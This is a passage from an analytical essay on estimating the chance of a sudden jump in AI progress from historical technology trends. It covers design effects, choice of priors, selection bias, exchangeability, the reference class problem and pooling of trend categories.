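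Statisticians who survey people by household or village have the same problem, since neighbours tend to resemble one another. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For clusters of $m$ members each:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike the members of a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than members of different clusters, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the clustered ones.

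The 38 trends fall into 21 areas, an average of 1.8 per area. Trends in the same area nearly always have the same outcome, and only structure heights and explosives include both a trend with a large robust jump and a trend without one. Setting $\rho$ at 0.7, a rough guess, gives a design effect of about 1.6. The 38 trends are then equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and the 95% interval widens to between 16% and 51%. The effective number may be even lower, because the areas differ in size and the largest ones contribute the most repetition.

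Counting areas instead of trends avoids guessing $\rho$. Nine of the 21 areas (43%) have at least one large robust jump, and the tables in Brown and colleagues give a Jeffreys interval of 24% to 64%. But three of the areas are passengers, messages and military payloads crossing the same ocean, and Grace points out that four of the ten events come from them. Merging these three into one leaves 7 of 19 areas (37%) with a jump, and an interval of 18% to 59%.

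The share with a jump is higher for areas than for trends because an area needs a jump on only one of its measures. The share of areas is the right figure for a forecaster who would count a jump on any of several measures of AI. For someone who has committed to a single index, the right figure is the share of trends, with the wider interval for about 24 trends.

The events may not be fully independent either. The *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable. Grace doubts either jump caused the other, but suggests the period may have been unusually favourable to lone enthusiasts with expensive, adventurous projects. If a common cause produced several of the ten, the Poisson interval is too narrow as well.

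### Errors of classification

These intervals take the list of ten as correct. Grace's margin of three entries either way makes seven and thirteen reasonable limits to try.

| | Seven events | Ten events | Thirteen events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the expected number of events | 2.8 to 14.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 6.9 to 22.2 |
| Areas with a large robust jump, after merging | 4 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
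| 95% interval for the share of areas | 8% to 43% | 18% to 59% | 31% to 73% |

The last two rows assume that each correction adds or removes one area. The share of trends depends on which events are removed. Removing the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge cuts the number of trends on the list from 12 to six. Removing the first cable, the R-7 and the Paris Gun cuts it only to 11, because the second cable and the 1919 flight keep two of those three trends on the list.

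The count depends on judgements that could have gone the other way. The Meidum Pyramid, built a few decades after Djoser's, was a further jump of more than 1,000 years. Grace does not count it as robust, because after one enormous jump it is unclear where the trend should go next. The second telegraph cable also followed an enormous jump in its trend, but it is on the list. Treating the two cases alike, by either dropping the cable or adding the pyramid, would change the count by one.

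The jump in height at Djoser's pyramid remains large even if the previous record was twice the listed figure. Grace is puzzled by that record of 13 metres, because the structure, a ziggurat, seems to have supported a temple of about the same height. If the old record was really 26 metres, the same method still gives a jump of about 1,800 years.

The choice of curve is a bigger worry. The *Great Eastern*'s jump of 400 years becomes one of 11 or 13 years when measured against a hyperbolic trend. The researchers measured seven of the other nine jumps against straight lines, and the sizes of those jumps change greatly if each line is replaced with an exponential curve through the same two points.

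| Event | Jump from a straight line (years) | Jump from an exponential curve (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First telegraph cable | 2,085 | about 200 |
| Second telegraph cable | 1,335 | about 12 |
| R-7 missile | about 500 | about 30 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 351 | about 100 |
| Paris Gun | 227 | about 60 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 140 | about 33 |
| George Washington Bridge | 132 | about 54 |

Five of the seven drop below a century. If the *Great Eastern* were measured against its hyperbola, only four of the ten events would remain large, and the flight would barely count as large. The exact interval for four events is 1.1 to 10.2.

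This is too harsh as a best estimate, because AI Impacts leaned towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases and used straight lines mainly where a record did not bend upwards. But a curve fitted to a handful of early points can easily be wrong, and the choice of curve affects many more entries than the three that Grace allowed for errors in the data. All ten events remain jumps of more than ten years whichever of these curves we use, although two only narrowly exceed ten years. A forecast with a ten-year threshold therefore has a firmer historical basis than one with a hundred-year threshold.

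Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* surveys 50 technologies and finds 12 big jumps, which gives a 95% interval of 14% to 37% for the probability of a jump. Counting only the four that Sempere expected to prove large and robust gives 3% to 18%. The two intervals barely overlap, so Sempere's guess about which jumps to count changes the estimate about as much as sampling error does.

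### When the prior decides the answer

With 12 jumps in 38 trends, any mild prior gives nearly the same answer. With fewer cases it doesn't. Laplace's rule of succession, the best-known rule for small samples, estimates the chance of success on the next trial after $S$ successes in $n$ trials as:

$$\frac{S+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession gives the posterior mean under a uniform prior. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate stays above zero even for something that hasn't happened yet. For the two AI trends in the study, neither of which jumped, the rule gives 25%. The Jeffreys prior, which adds half a success and half a failure, gives 17%. With only two cases, the choice between these priors changes the estimate by eight percentage points.

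For events spread over time, Laplace's rule has a worse defect because its estimate depends on the length chosen for a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is one in three. If a trial is a year, the chance over the same decade is 48%, and it approaches 50% as the trials get shorter. The rule starts by giving each trial an even chance of success, so changing the trial's length changes the prior.

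Sevilla and Erdil remove the trials altogether. They suppose that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, so the number in $T$ years follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda T$. They then look for a prior that gives the same answer whether the forecaster measures time in years or in months, and the only one is proportional to $1/\lambda$. After $S$ events in $T$ years, the posterior for $\lambda$ is a Gamma distribution with shape $S$ and rate $T$. The chance of no event in the next $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$ for any given rate, and averaging it over the posterior gives:

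$$P(\text{no event in } t \text{ years}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{T^{S}\lambda^{S-1}e^{-\lambda T}}{\Gamma(S)}\,d\lambda = \left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}$$

This formula fails when $S$ is zero because it gives an event zero probability. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual event, which changes the exponent to $-(S+1)$. The exponent stays at $-S$ if the forecaster starts measuring time at the first known event. The record was then bound to contain an event, so its presence is not evidence.

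Data on Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more show how quickly the prior loses influence. Using the last three earthquakes, the new rule gives a 62% chance of another before 2030, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Using the last 14, the new rule gives 56% and Laplace's rule with annual trials gives 60%. Ten events are therefore enough to make the choice between these two rules fairly unimportant, but the choice still matters when the only data are a single trend with no jumps.

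The record for chess ratings, for example, covers 34 years without a large robust jump. The time-invariant rule gives a 23% chance of one in the next ten years, while the historical rate of 0.1% a year gives about 1%. The 23% comes almost entirely from the virtual event. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs badly when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, and the other trends are a good reason to expect a long wait here.

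*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed the same difficulty for a technology that had not yet arrived. It counted each year since 1956 as a failed attempt to build AGI, and Laplace's rule then gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, and hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that quickly. The ten-year figure would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

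Davidson replaced the automatic 50% with two numbers that the forecaster has to choose. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first year of trying. The number of virtual successes sets the strength of the prior, meaning how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is $1/N$, there are $v$ virtual successes and $n$ attempts have failed, then:

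$$P(\text{success on the next trial}) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which two forecasters both start with an estimated 1 in 100 chance of success. After 100 failures, the forecaster with one virtual success lowers the estimate to 1 in 200, while the forecaster with ten lowers it only to 1 in 110.

Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. The report deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were, so the estimate is not a forecast for today, but it shows how much the prior matters when there have been no successes. With annual trials from 1956, one virtual success and the same 64 years of failure, a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 gives 9%, 1 in 300 gives 4% and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson chose this range of first-trial probabilities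 by looking at how long other ambitious technologies had taken, and described the arguments for it as fairly weak.

For jumps, the historical rate can supply the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 a year and the prior has one virtual success, the annual chance falls to 1 in 1,034 after the 34 years of chess without a jump, and the chance over the next ten years is just under 1%. The strength of the prior makes little difference, since with ten virtual successes, about as many as ten independent events could justify, the annual chance would be 1 in 1,003. When jumps are this rare, a few decades without one provide little evidence about the rate, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting probability.

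The strength of the prior matters more when estimating the share of trends that ever jump. Suppose a sceptic starts at 10% and then learns that 7 of the 19 merged areas jumped. The estimate rises to 31% if the prior counts as much as five observed areas, but only to 23% if it counts as much as 20. A forecaster who reports only the final estimate leaves out a choice that changes it by eight points.

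### Whether smaller jumps help

The study also contains many smaller or less clear jumps, which might help to predict the rare large ones if the steps in a trend follow a recognisable distribution. Grace raised this idea in 2020 as an open question. Seismologists do something similar when they use frequent small earthquakes to estimate how often rare big ones occur.

Of the 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 were of at least 100. The simplest distribution to try is a power law, in which the proportion of jumps larger than $x$ years falls by the same factor each time $x$ is multiplied by ten:

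$$P(\text{size} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^{-\alpha} \qquad\qquad \alpha = \log_{10}\frac{88}{39} \approx 0.35$$

An exponent this low means an extremely heavy tail. A jump that reaches ten years has a 44% chance of reaching 100, and one that reaches 100 has the same chance of reaching 1,000. When the exponent is below one, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average size in any sample depends mostly on its largest jump. If the law held, the 88 jumps would give a much better estimate of the rate of large jumps than the 14 large robust ones.

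The law predicts 17 jumps of at least 1,000 years, which matches the data. But it also predicts about eight jumps of at least 10,000 years, and the data contain none. The largest jump, the Eiffel Tower's, was 9,449 years before rounding.

But the good fit at 1,000 years probably has little to do with how technologies advance. Sixty-eight of the 88 jumps are not robust, including 25 of the 39 large ones. Some jumps come from very sparse records, such as book production, which has one data point every 50 or 100 years and shows five jumps, four of them large. Grace is not surprised that a noisy trend sampled once a century is sometimes a century ahead of its curve.

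Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also produces heavy tails by itself, because when a record has been rising very slowly, a modest gain can equal thousands of years of progress. The Eiffel Tower was not quite twice as tall as the Washington Monument, the previous record-holder, yet by this measure it was a larger jump than nuclear weapons, which increased explosive power by weight more than two-thousandfold.

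Restricting the calculation to robust jumps does not solve this. Fourteen of the 20 robust jumps are large, which gives an even lower exponent of 0.15. But a jump from an ambiguous trend has to be bigger before a researcher will call it robust, so the test removes small jumps more often than large ones and makes the tail look heavier than it is. The smaller jumps can be counted directly for a forecast with a ten-year threshold, but they are a poor basis for extrapolating to centuries.

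### Evidence from every yearly step

A different approach is to model all of a technology's progress, ordinary years included. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 with statistically significant improvement. They modelled the logarithm of cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

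$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the cost changes by an average amount $\mu$, which differs between technologies, plus a random shock $n_t$. The shocks accumulate, so an unusually good year permanently lowers the path of future costs.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each up to 20 years ahead. For each forecast, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes. After they rescaled the errors for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, the errors closely followed a Student distribution, a bell-shaped curve that accounts for the uncertainty in estimating volatility from little data. They found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than this distribution implies. Some trends did break, but the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Over the longest horizons,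 progress tended to be slower than predicted.

The 6,391 forecasts overlap, so they are not independent observations, and neither are the 38 trends. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial copies of the whole data set and compared the real errors with the simulated ones. They also found that good years tend to follow good years. A model without this persistence predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Most of the records were too short to measure persistence separately for each technology, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them. The follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. It also uses one value for all technologies, which it describes as a "delicate assumption".

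In this model, a ten-year jump is almost impossible for most technologies. Solar panels, for example, became about 10% cheaper each year, and the yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. An extra ten years of progress in one year would require a shock of 1.0, or nearly seven standard deviations. If shocks are normally distributed, one that large happens less than once in a billion years.

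Slow, noisy trends, by contrast, can produce a ten-year jump by chance. Primary aluminium improved by about 2% a year with shocks of 0.08, so a ten-year jump needs a shock of only 2.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.6% in any year and roughly 20% over the 40 years of data. Ordinary noise can therefore explain many of the moderate jumps in slow trends, which supports Grace's decision to judge robustness separately. It cannot explain a hundred-year jump, which would take 25 standard deviations even in aluminium.

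The absence of heavy tails in the cost data is compatible with the historical list. The 53 series contain about 950 yearly steps. At a rate of 0.1% a year, a forecaster should expect about one large robust jump among them, and there is a 39% chance of none. The data are therefore good evidence about ordinary variation, but they can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% a year from a rate close to zero. They make a rate as high as 1% a year hard to believe for technologies of this kind, because we would then expect nine or ten large jumps in the same data.

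## Judging whether past trends can stand in for the new one

The intervals calculated so far describe what another batch of trends like AI Impacts' 38 would show. Applying them to AI assumes that AI is one more trend of the same sort. Statisticians call the precise version of this assumption exchangeability. The trends can differ a great deal, as long as the forecaster has no information about which are more likely to jump.

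### Exchangeability and learning from past cases

Let $x_i$ be 1 if trend $i$ contains a jump and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's beliefs about $n$ trends amount to a probability for every possible pattern of jumps. The trends are exchangeable for that forecaster if shuffling the labels never changes any of these probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi$$

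With three trends, the forecaster must consider "only bridges jump" and "only ships jump" equally probable. *Modelling* (Bernardo and Smith, 2000), a textbook chapter on the origins of statistical models, describes this as a judgement that the labels are uninformative.

Independence is a different assumption, and it makes learning impossible. If the trends are independent, the probability of any pattern is the product of the separate probabilities, and so:

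$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_{n+1})$$

Someone certain that each trend independently has a 30% chance of jumping would still give the next trend a 30% chance after seeing a hundred jumps in a row.

The forecaster from the first section, who thought the share of trends with a jump was either 10% or 50%, has beliefs that are exchangeable but not independent. For this forecaster, the chance that two given trends both jump is the average of 1% and 25%, or 13%, whereas independence would make it 9%. One observed jump therefore raises the forecast for the next trend from 30% to 43%. The labels still don't matter, because "the first jumps and the second doesn't" has the same probability as the reverse, 17%.

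The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 that all exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no cases have this structure. For any such beliefs there is a distribution $Q$ such that:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^n \theta^{x_i}(1-\theta)^{1-x_i}\,dQ(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the long-run share of trends that would jump, and $Q$ is the forecaster's prior for that share. A forecaster who considers the labels uninformative must therefore reason as if the trends jumped independently, each with the same unknown probability.

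The proof in Bernardo and Smith starts with a large number of trends, $N$, of which $y$ jump. Under exchangeability, every arrangement of the $y$ jumps is equally likely, so looking at the first few trends is like drawing balls without replacement from an urn of $N$ balls, $y$ of them marked. As $N$ grows, removing a few balls hardly changes the mix, and the draws become indistinguishable from independent draws, each with probability $y/N$ of being marked.

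This justifies learning a rate from past cases. A forecaster only has to believe that the labels carry no information about jumps, not that bridges and superconductors advance by the same mechanism. Bayes' rule then turns the prior $Q$ into a posterior, and only the number of jumps matters. The forecaster will learn from the past cases unless they are already certain of the rate. But Bernardo (1996) warns in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* that the theorem proves only that a prior exists and doesn't supply it, so the uniform and Jeffreys priors used earlier are still choices.

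An exchangeable prior for schools allows any amount of variation among them, though people often confuse exchangeability with sameness. The prior becomes inappropriate only when the analyst knows beforehand which schools are likely to do better. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) describes a 1972 objection by the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who doubted that such a prior was realistic when the records showed that schools differ widely. Those differences alone do not make the prior inappropriate. But Kempthorne also pointed to students' social and ethnic backgrounds, which help indicate which schools are likely to do better, and this part of his objection stands until the model includes them.

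### Alike within kinds, and limited in number

Often a forecaster can treat some cases as interchangeable with each other but not with the rest, which is called partial exchangeability. Bernardo and Smith imagine repeatedly tossing a drawing pin and recording whether it lands point up. If the tosses alternate between a metal pin and a plastic-coated one, most people would treat the metal tosses as exchangeable with one another, and likewise the plastic ones, but would not treat a metal toss as exchangeable with a plastic one. Each pin then has its own unknown rate of landing point up, and the forecaster needs a joint prior for the two rates. If that prior treats the rates as independent, a thousand metal tosses carry no information about the plastic pin.

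A forecaster could sort technology trends into kinds, such as physical measures and measures of whole industries, or trends before and after 1800. The forecaster then has to decide which kind AI belongs to and how much weight to give the other kinds.

De Finetti's theorem also requires an infinite series of cases. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes that a finite set of cases can be exchangeable without behaving like draws at an unknown rate. Suppose a forecaster knows that exactly two of three trends jumped, but not which two. The trends are exchangeable, and each has a two-thirds chance of having jumped. Learning that the first one jumped lowers the chance for the second to one half, whereas with an unknown rate it would raise that chance.

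Bernardo and Smith use the same example to show that some exchangeable sets cannot be extended to include another member. If a fourth trend were exchangeable with these three, every group of three would have to contain exactly two jumps. There are four such groups, and each trend belongs to three of them, so three times the number of jumps would have to equal eight, which is impossible because the number of jumps must be whole.

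*Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) shows that if $k$ yes-or-no cases come from a larger exchangeable set of $n$, some mixture of independent draws gives every event involving those cases a probability within $4k/n$ of the forecaster's. For the 38 past trends and the new one, $k$ is 39, so guaranteeing an error of at most five percentage points requires a set of at least 3,120 trends. Someone who regards the 38 as a sample from the thousands of measures that historians of technology could have compiled can meet this requirement. If the pool is the roughly ninety suggestions that AI Impacts collected, the bound exceeds one and guarantees nothing.

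### AI as the next case

Even if the 38 trends are exchangeable with one another, AI may not be exchangeable with them. Lindley and Novick (1981) make this point about statistics in general in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*. They define inference as using data on a set of units to draw conclusions about a further unit, and complain that standard methods concentrate on the data and neglect how the new unit is related to them. A new unit belongs with the old ones only if the whole set, including the new unit, is exchangeable.

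A medical example from Lindley and Novick shows that part of the evidence can apply to a new case when the rest doesn't. In a set of 100 patients, 20% have a disease. A test is positive for 80% of those with the disease and 30% of those without, so a patient who tests positive has a 40% chance of having it. If a new patient comes from another city, a doctor may well think that the test works the same way there but the disease is more common. If it is twice as common, a positive result means a 64% chance of disease. Lindley and Novick would say that the new patient is exchangeable with the others in test result given disease status, but not in disease status.

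A forecaster can accept some of the evidence on past jumps without accepting all of it. Of the 20 trends with a jump of at least ten years, 14 also had a lasting change in growth. A forecaster might use that proportion as the probability of a lasting change in AI's growth if AI does jump, and still reject 32% as the probability of a large jump.

Lindley and Novick also consider which features to sort by. In another invented data set, 50% of treated patients recover and only 40% of untreated ones, yet the untreated do better among both men (70% against 60%) and women (30% against 20%). The doctor had given the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often anyway. Sorting by sex is right here, and it shows that the treatment is bad. But suppose the same numbers describe two varieties of a plant, with yield in place of recovery and height in place of sex. The variety affects the height, so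 a farmer should ignore height and plant the variety with the better overall yield. Forecasters should therefore sort trends by features they could have known before a jump, such as the earlier pace of progress. They should not sort by how famous a technology became, because a jump may have made it famous.

One way to test for exchangeability is to imagine having forgotten how "pyramid height", "explosive energy" and "AI capability" turned out, then being told that exactly one of them contains a jump of more than a century and being offered a prize for naming it. A forecaster who considers the three exchangeable would be happy to choose at random. I doubt many people would be, because we know so much about how the three differ.

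| Difference | Past trends | AI | What the 38 trends can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era | From prehistory to 2018 | The present | Whether jumps became more common after 1800, though scarce early data blur the comparison |
| Length of record | From three years to more than 11,000 | A few decades at most | Whether longer records contain more jumps, which counting per year partly corrects |
| Pace of progress | Often decades between records | Weeks or months between records | Whether faster trends jump less often, though few trends are comparably fast |
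| Kind of measure | Mostly physical quantities, such as height or speed | Often a composite of test scores | Whether some kinds jump more often, from small groups |
| Who does the research | People | People and, increasingly, AI systems | Nothing |

A difference between AI and past trends undermines exchangeability only if the forecaster has some idea whether it makes a jump more or less likely. AI's faster pace should make a jump equal to a century of earlier progress rarer than it was for pyramids, because a century of progress on a fast trend is an enormous amount. AI's later era seems to make a jump more likely, since 11 of the 14 large robust jumps came after 1800. The switch from physical measures to test scores might raise or lower the chance, and a forecaster with no view on that has no reason to treat AI differently because of it.

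The data can test these differences only crudely, because the 38 trends carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. If those were split into two equal groups, the shares with a jump would have to differ by about 37 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Particle accelerators and telecommunications both improved fast and had no ten-year jump, but that could easily be chance. If 37% of areas have a large robust jump, two areas chosen at random will both lack one 40% of the time.

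Sempere compared broad and narrow fields on the Wikipedia list after AI Impacts suggested in its reply that broad fields, such as robotics, might jump more often than narrow ones, such as condoms. Big jumps occurred in 5 of 21 broad fields and 7 of 29 narrow ones, or 24% of each. Medium jumps occurred in 29% of broad fields and 10% of narrow ones. Sempere sorted the fields partly by intuition, but on this evidence a forecaster interested in big jumps can ignore how broad a field is.

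Comparing past trends cannot address the last row of the table, because none of the 38 technologies helped with the research that improved it. Evidence about what happens when a technology does help must come from elsewhere.

### How the selection of trends inflates the count

AI Impacts preferred trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. This is another reason those trends aren't exchangeable with AI, even if the technologies are otherwise similar, just as patients in a hospital aren't exchangeable with people in the street.

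The AI Impacts reply to Sempere describes the selection as a funnel with five stages.

| Stage | How a technology reaches it |
|---|---|
| All technologies | No selection |
| Candidates | Someone suggests that progress may have been abrupt |
| Strong candidates | Brief research makes the case look worth pursuing |
| Jumps | The data show more than ten years of unexpected progress |
| Large robust jumps | The jump is especially large and does not depend much on the method |

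In this scheme, 32% of strong candidates reached the last stage. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that become strong candidates. If 32% of those reach the last stage, about 8% of all technologies have a large robust jump, which agrees with Sempere's guess that a third of the big jumps would survive closer study.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough check on that guess. Eight of Sempere's technologies were also in AI Impacts' study, and Sempere had listed seven of them as plausibly big jumps. AI Impacts had confirmed three as jumps, all large and robust. That is 3 of those 7, or 43%, and 3 of 8 if the other technology is included. Sempere pointed out that if the true rate were 32%, three successes in eight would be about as likely as two (27% and 28%). The result is consistent with a rate of a third, but the check is weak because the 95% interval for 3 in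 7 runs from 14% to 77%.

Bayes' rule shows how much selection could have inflated the 32%. Suppose that a share $p$ of all trends contain a large robust jump, and that researchers are $k$ times as likely to pick a trend with one as a trend without. The share in the sample, $q$, will then be:

$$q = \frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)} \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}$$

The correction is simpler in odds, because we only have to divide them by $k$. The sample has 12 trends with a jump and 26 without. If trends with jumps were three times as likely to be picked, the odds in the wider population are 4 to 26, so about 13% of trends have a jump. If they were ten times as likely, the odds are 1.2 to 26, or about 4%.

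| How much likelier researchers were to pick a trend with a jump | Share of all trends with a jump | 95% interval, for 24 effective trends |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 32% | 16% to 51% |
| 3 times | 13% | 6% to 26% |
| 10 times | 4% | 2% to 9% |

The annual rate also falls. It averages 0.2% for trends with a large robust jump and zero for the others, so the average over all trends is roughly 0.03% in the second row and 0.01% in the third.

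Nobody knows $k$, and it can't be estimated from the 38 trends alone, because a high share of jumps in the sample could come from either frequent jumps or strong selection. Sempere's less selective list allows a rough estimate. If its 4 in 50 is right for technologies in general, $k$ must be about 5 to explain AI Impacts' 12 in 38. Comparing Sempere's 12 big jumps with the 15 trends that had a large jump of any kind, robust or not, gives about 2. Both comparisons mix technologies with trends and rely on Sempere's impressions, but they make a $k$ of two to five seem more plausible than ten. That range corresponds to a share between 8% and 18%.

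How much of this correction to apply to AI depends on why the forecaster is considering AI. It was not picked at random, since many people suspect that it will jump, which is enough to make it a candidate in AI Impacts' funnel. The reply to Sempere suggested that the 42% it calculated from the overlap might be about right if AI is best seen as one of the broad, promising categories. But many of the people who suggested past technologies already knew what had happened to them. Nobody knows that about AI yet, so suspicions that it will jump are weaker evidence, and 32% is probably still too high for this reason.

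### When "upper bound" is the wrong reading

This selection is why AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound, but short records lower the figures by hiding jumps. The image-recognition results cover three years, and only the last could have registered as a jump. The researchers also deliberately skipped measures very close to those they already knew contained jumps, though a count of every possible measure would have to include them. AI Impacts gives the example of explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb.

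The hidden jumps are probably too few to cancel the effect of selection. If AI Impacts had been able to study each of the 26 trends without a large robust jump for another hundred years, then at 0.1% a year, two or three of them would have shown one. The share of trends with one would have risen from 32% to about 38%. Among the 12 trends that did have a large robust jump, 17% had at least one more. This rises only to 20% if we leave out trends that the researchers had not searched far enough to find another.

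Apart from sampling error, 32% is therefore a reasonable rough ceiling on the share of similar trends that jump during similar periods of observation. The share could be higher over a much longer period, and so could the chance that at least one of many measures of a technology will jump. The probability for a particular trend could also be higher, because even if only 5% of all trends jump, most of the trends in some small group may do so. The dispute about AI is partly over whether it belongs to such a group.

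### The reference class problem

Philosophers have known this difficulty, called the reference class problem, since the nineteenth century. A single case belongs to many classes, an event's frequency can differ between them, and the case doesn't determine which frequency to use. The English logician John Venn discussed the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so these two frequencies alone don't determine whether he should go.

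The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible when the classes are nested and the data plentiful, as in life insurance. But the narrowest class for AI in the historical study contains only the two AI trends, which are too few for reliable statistics. Widening the class improves the statistics but makes the cases less relevant, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify when to stop. Classes can also overlap without either containing the other, like Englishmen and people with tuberculosis in Venn's example. AI is both a fast-moving technology and one that attracts huge investment, and AI Impacts has no statistics for trends that combine the two.

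Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main interpretations of probability other than frequentism also face versions of the reference class problem whenever they give real guidance on what to believe. Exchangeability doesn't avoid it either, since deciding which trends AI is exchangeable with means choosing a class. But Lindley and Novick think their formulation makes the choice easier to examine. Adding one unusual case to a very large class has no effect on the long-run frequency, so the frequency doesn't show whether the case belongs. The same case can easily break exchangeability, so a forecaster has to consider whether it fits.

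Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional, which would remove part of the problem. "The probability that AI jumps" is then incomplete, like "the distance to London". The probability can be 32% given only that AI is one of AI Impacts' trends, and 8% given only that it is a technology on a Wikipedia list, without contradiction. Hájek accepts that someone making a decision still needs to know which conditional probability to act on. The usual answer is to condition on everything one knows, but then AI is the only member of its class, so there is no frequency to use.

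A forecaster can at least report several classes side by side, so readers can see how much the choice of class matters. The figures below are for a large robust jump at some point in a trend's recorded history. The estimate for AI trends uses the Jeffreys prior because the raw share would be zero.

| What AI is taken to be | Cases with a jump | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trend that AI Impacts might have chosen | 12 of 38 | 32% | 16% to 51% |
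| An area that AI Impacts might have chosen, after merging | 7 of 19 | 37% | 18% to 59% |
| Any similar trend, if jumps tripled the chance of selection | Corrected from 12 of 38 | 13% | 6% to 26% |
| A technology on the Wikipedia list, judged strictly | 4 of 50 | 8% | 3% to 18% |
| A trend in AI | 0 of 2 | 17% | 0% to 67% |

Whether the choice of class matters depends on how likely a jump must be before an organisation prepares for it. Every estimate in the table is above 5%, so an organisation with that threshold can prepare without deciding which class is right. If its threshold is 20%, it has to decide which comparison it believes, because only the first two of the five estimates are above that level.

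## Choosing between all trends and similar trends

A forecaster who accepts AI Impacts' trends as a guide to AI still has to decide whether to use all 38 or only the ones most like AI. Using unsuitable cases causes one kind of error (bias), and having too few cases causes another (variance). Reducing one usually means accepting more of the other.

### Large jumps by kind of measure

AI Impacts sorted its measures by subject and by how close they come to the purpose of the work. Technical measures concern basic physical quantities, such as light intensity, while product measures concern things people use, such as ships. A feature is a desirable characteristic that isn't the main purpose, such as a ship's size. A performance measure comes close to the main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Three combinations of these categories had enough trends to compare.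 The counts below include all large jumps, robust or not.

| Kind of measure | Trends with a large jump | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 11 of 16 | 69% | 41% to 89% |
| Technical features | 3 of 8 | 38% | 9% to 76% |
| Product performance | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 46% |
| All others | 1 of 8 | 13% | 0.3% to 53% |
| All trends | 15 of 38 | 39% | 24% to 57% |

Giving every new trend the overall rate of 39% is complete pooling, and giving each one the rate of its own kind is no pooling. An index of AI ability is closest to a measure of product performance, so its probability of a large jump is 39% with complete pooling and zero with no pooling. Six trends can't justify a forecast of zero. If the true share were 46%, six trends in a row would still lack a large jump 2.5% of the time, which is how the exact method arrives at its upper limit:

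$$1 - 0.025^{1/6} \approx 0.46$$

The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Let $p$ be the true share for one kind of measure, with $n$ trends of that kind on record, and let $\bar p$ be the average share across all $N$ trends. The two approaches then have roughly these errors:

$$\text{no pooling: } \frac{p(1-p)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{complete pooling: } (\bar p - p)^2 + \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N}$$

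For the six performance measures, the typical error (the square root of these figures) depends heavily on the true share.

| True share for performance measures | Typical error with no pooling | Typical error with complete pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 points | 31 points |
| 25% | 18 points | 17 points |
| 40% | 20 points | 8 points |

Complete pooling is more accurate if the true share is between about 24% and 58%. Outside that range, using only the six similar trends is more accurate. The forecaster doesn't know the true share, and six trends are too few to determine whether it is in that range. If the true share were 24%, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing no large jump in six trends. The best estimate is probably between zero and 39%, and a hierarchical model can calculate a compromise.

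The six may also add less evidence than they seem to. Chess ratings and image recognition error rates both measure how well a program does its job, so both AI trends in the study probably belong to this group. If so, a forecaster who has already accounted for the smooth record in AI should not count those two trends again.

### Whether the kinds really differ

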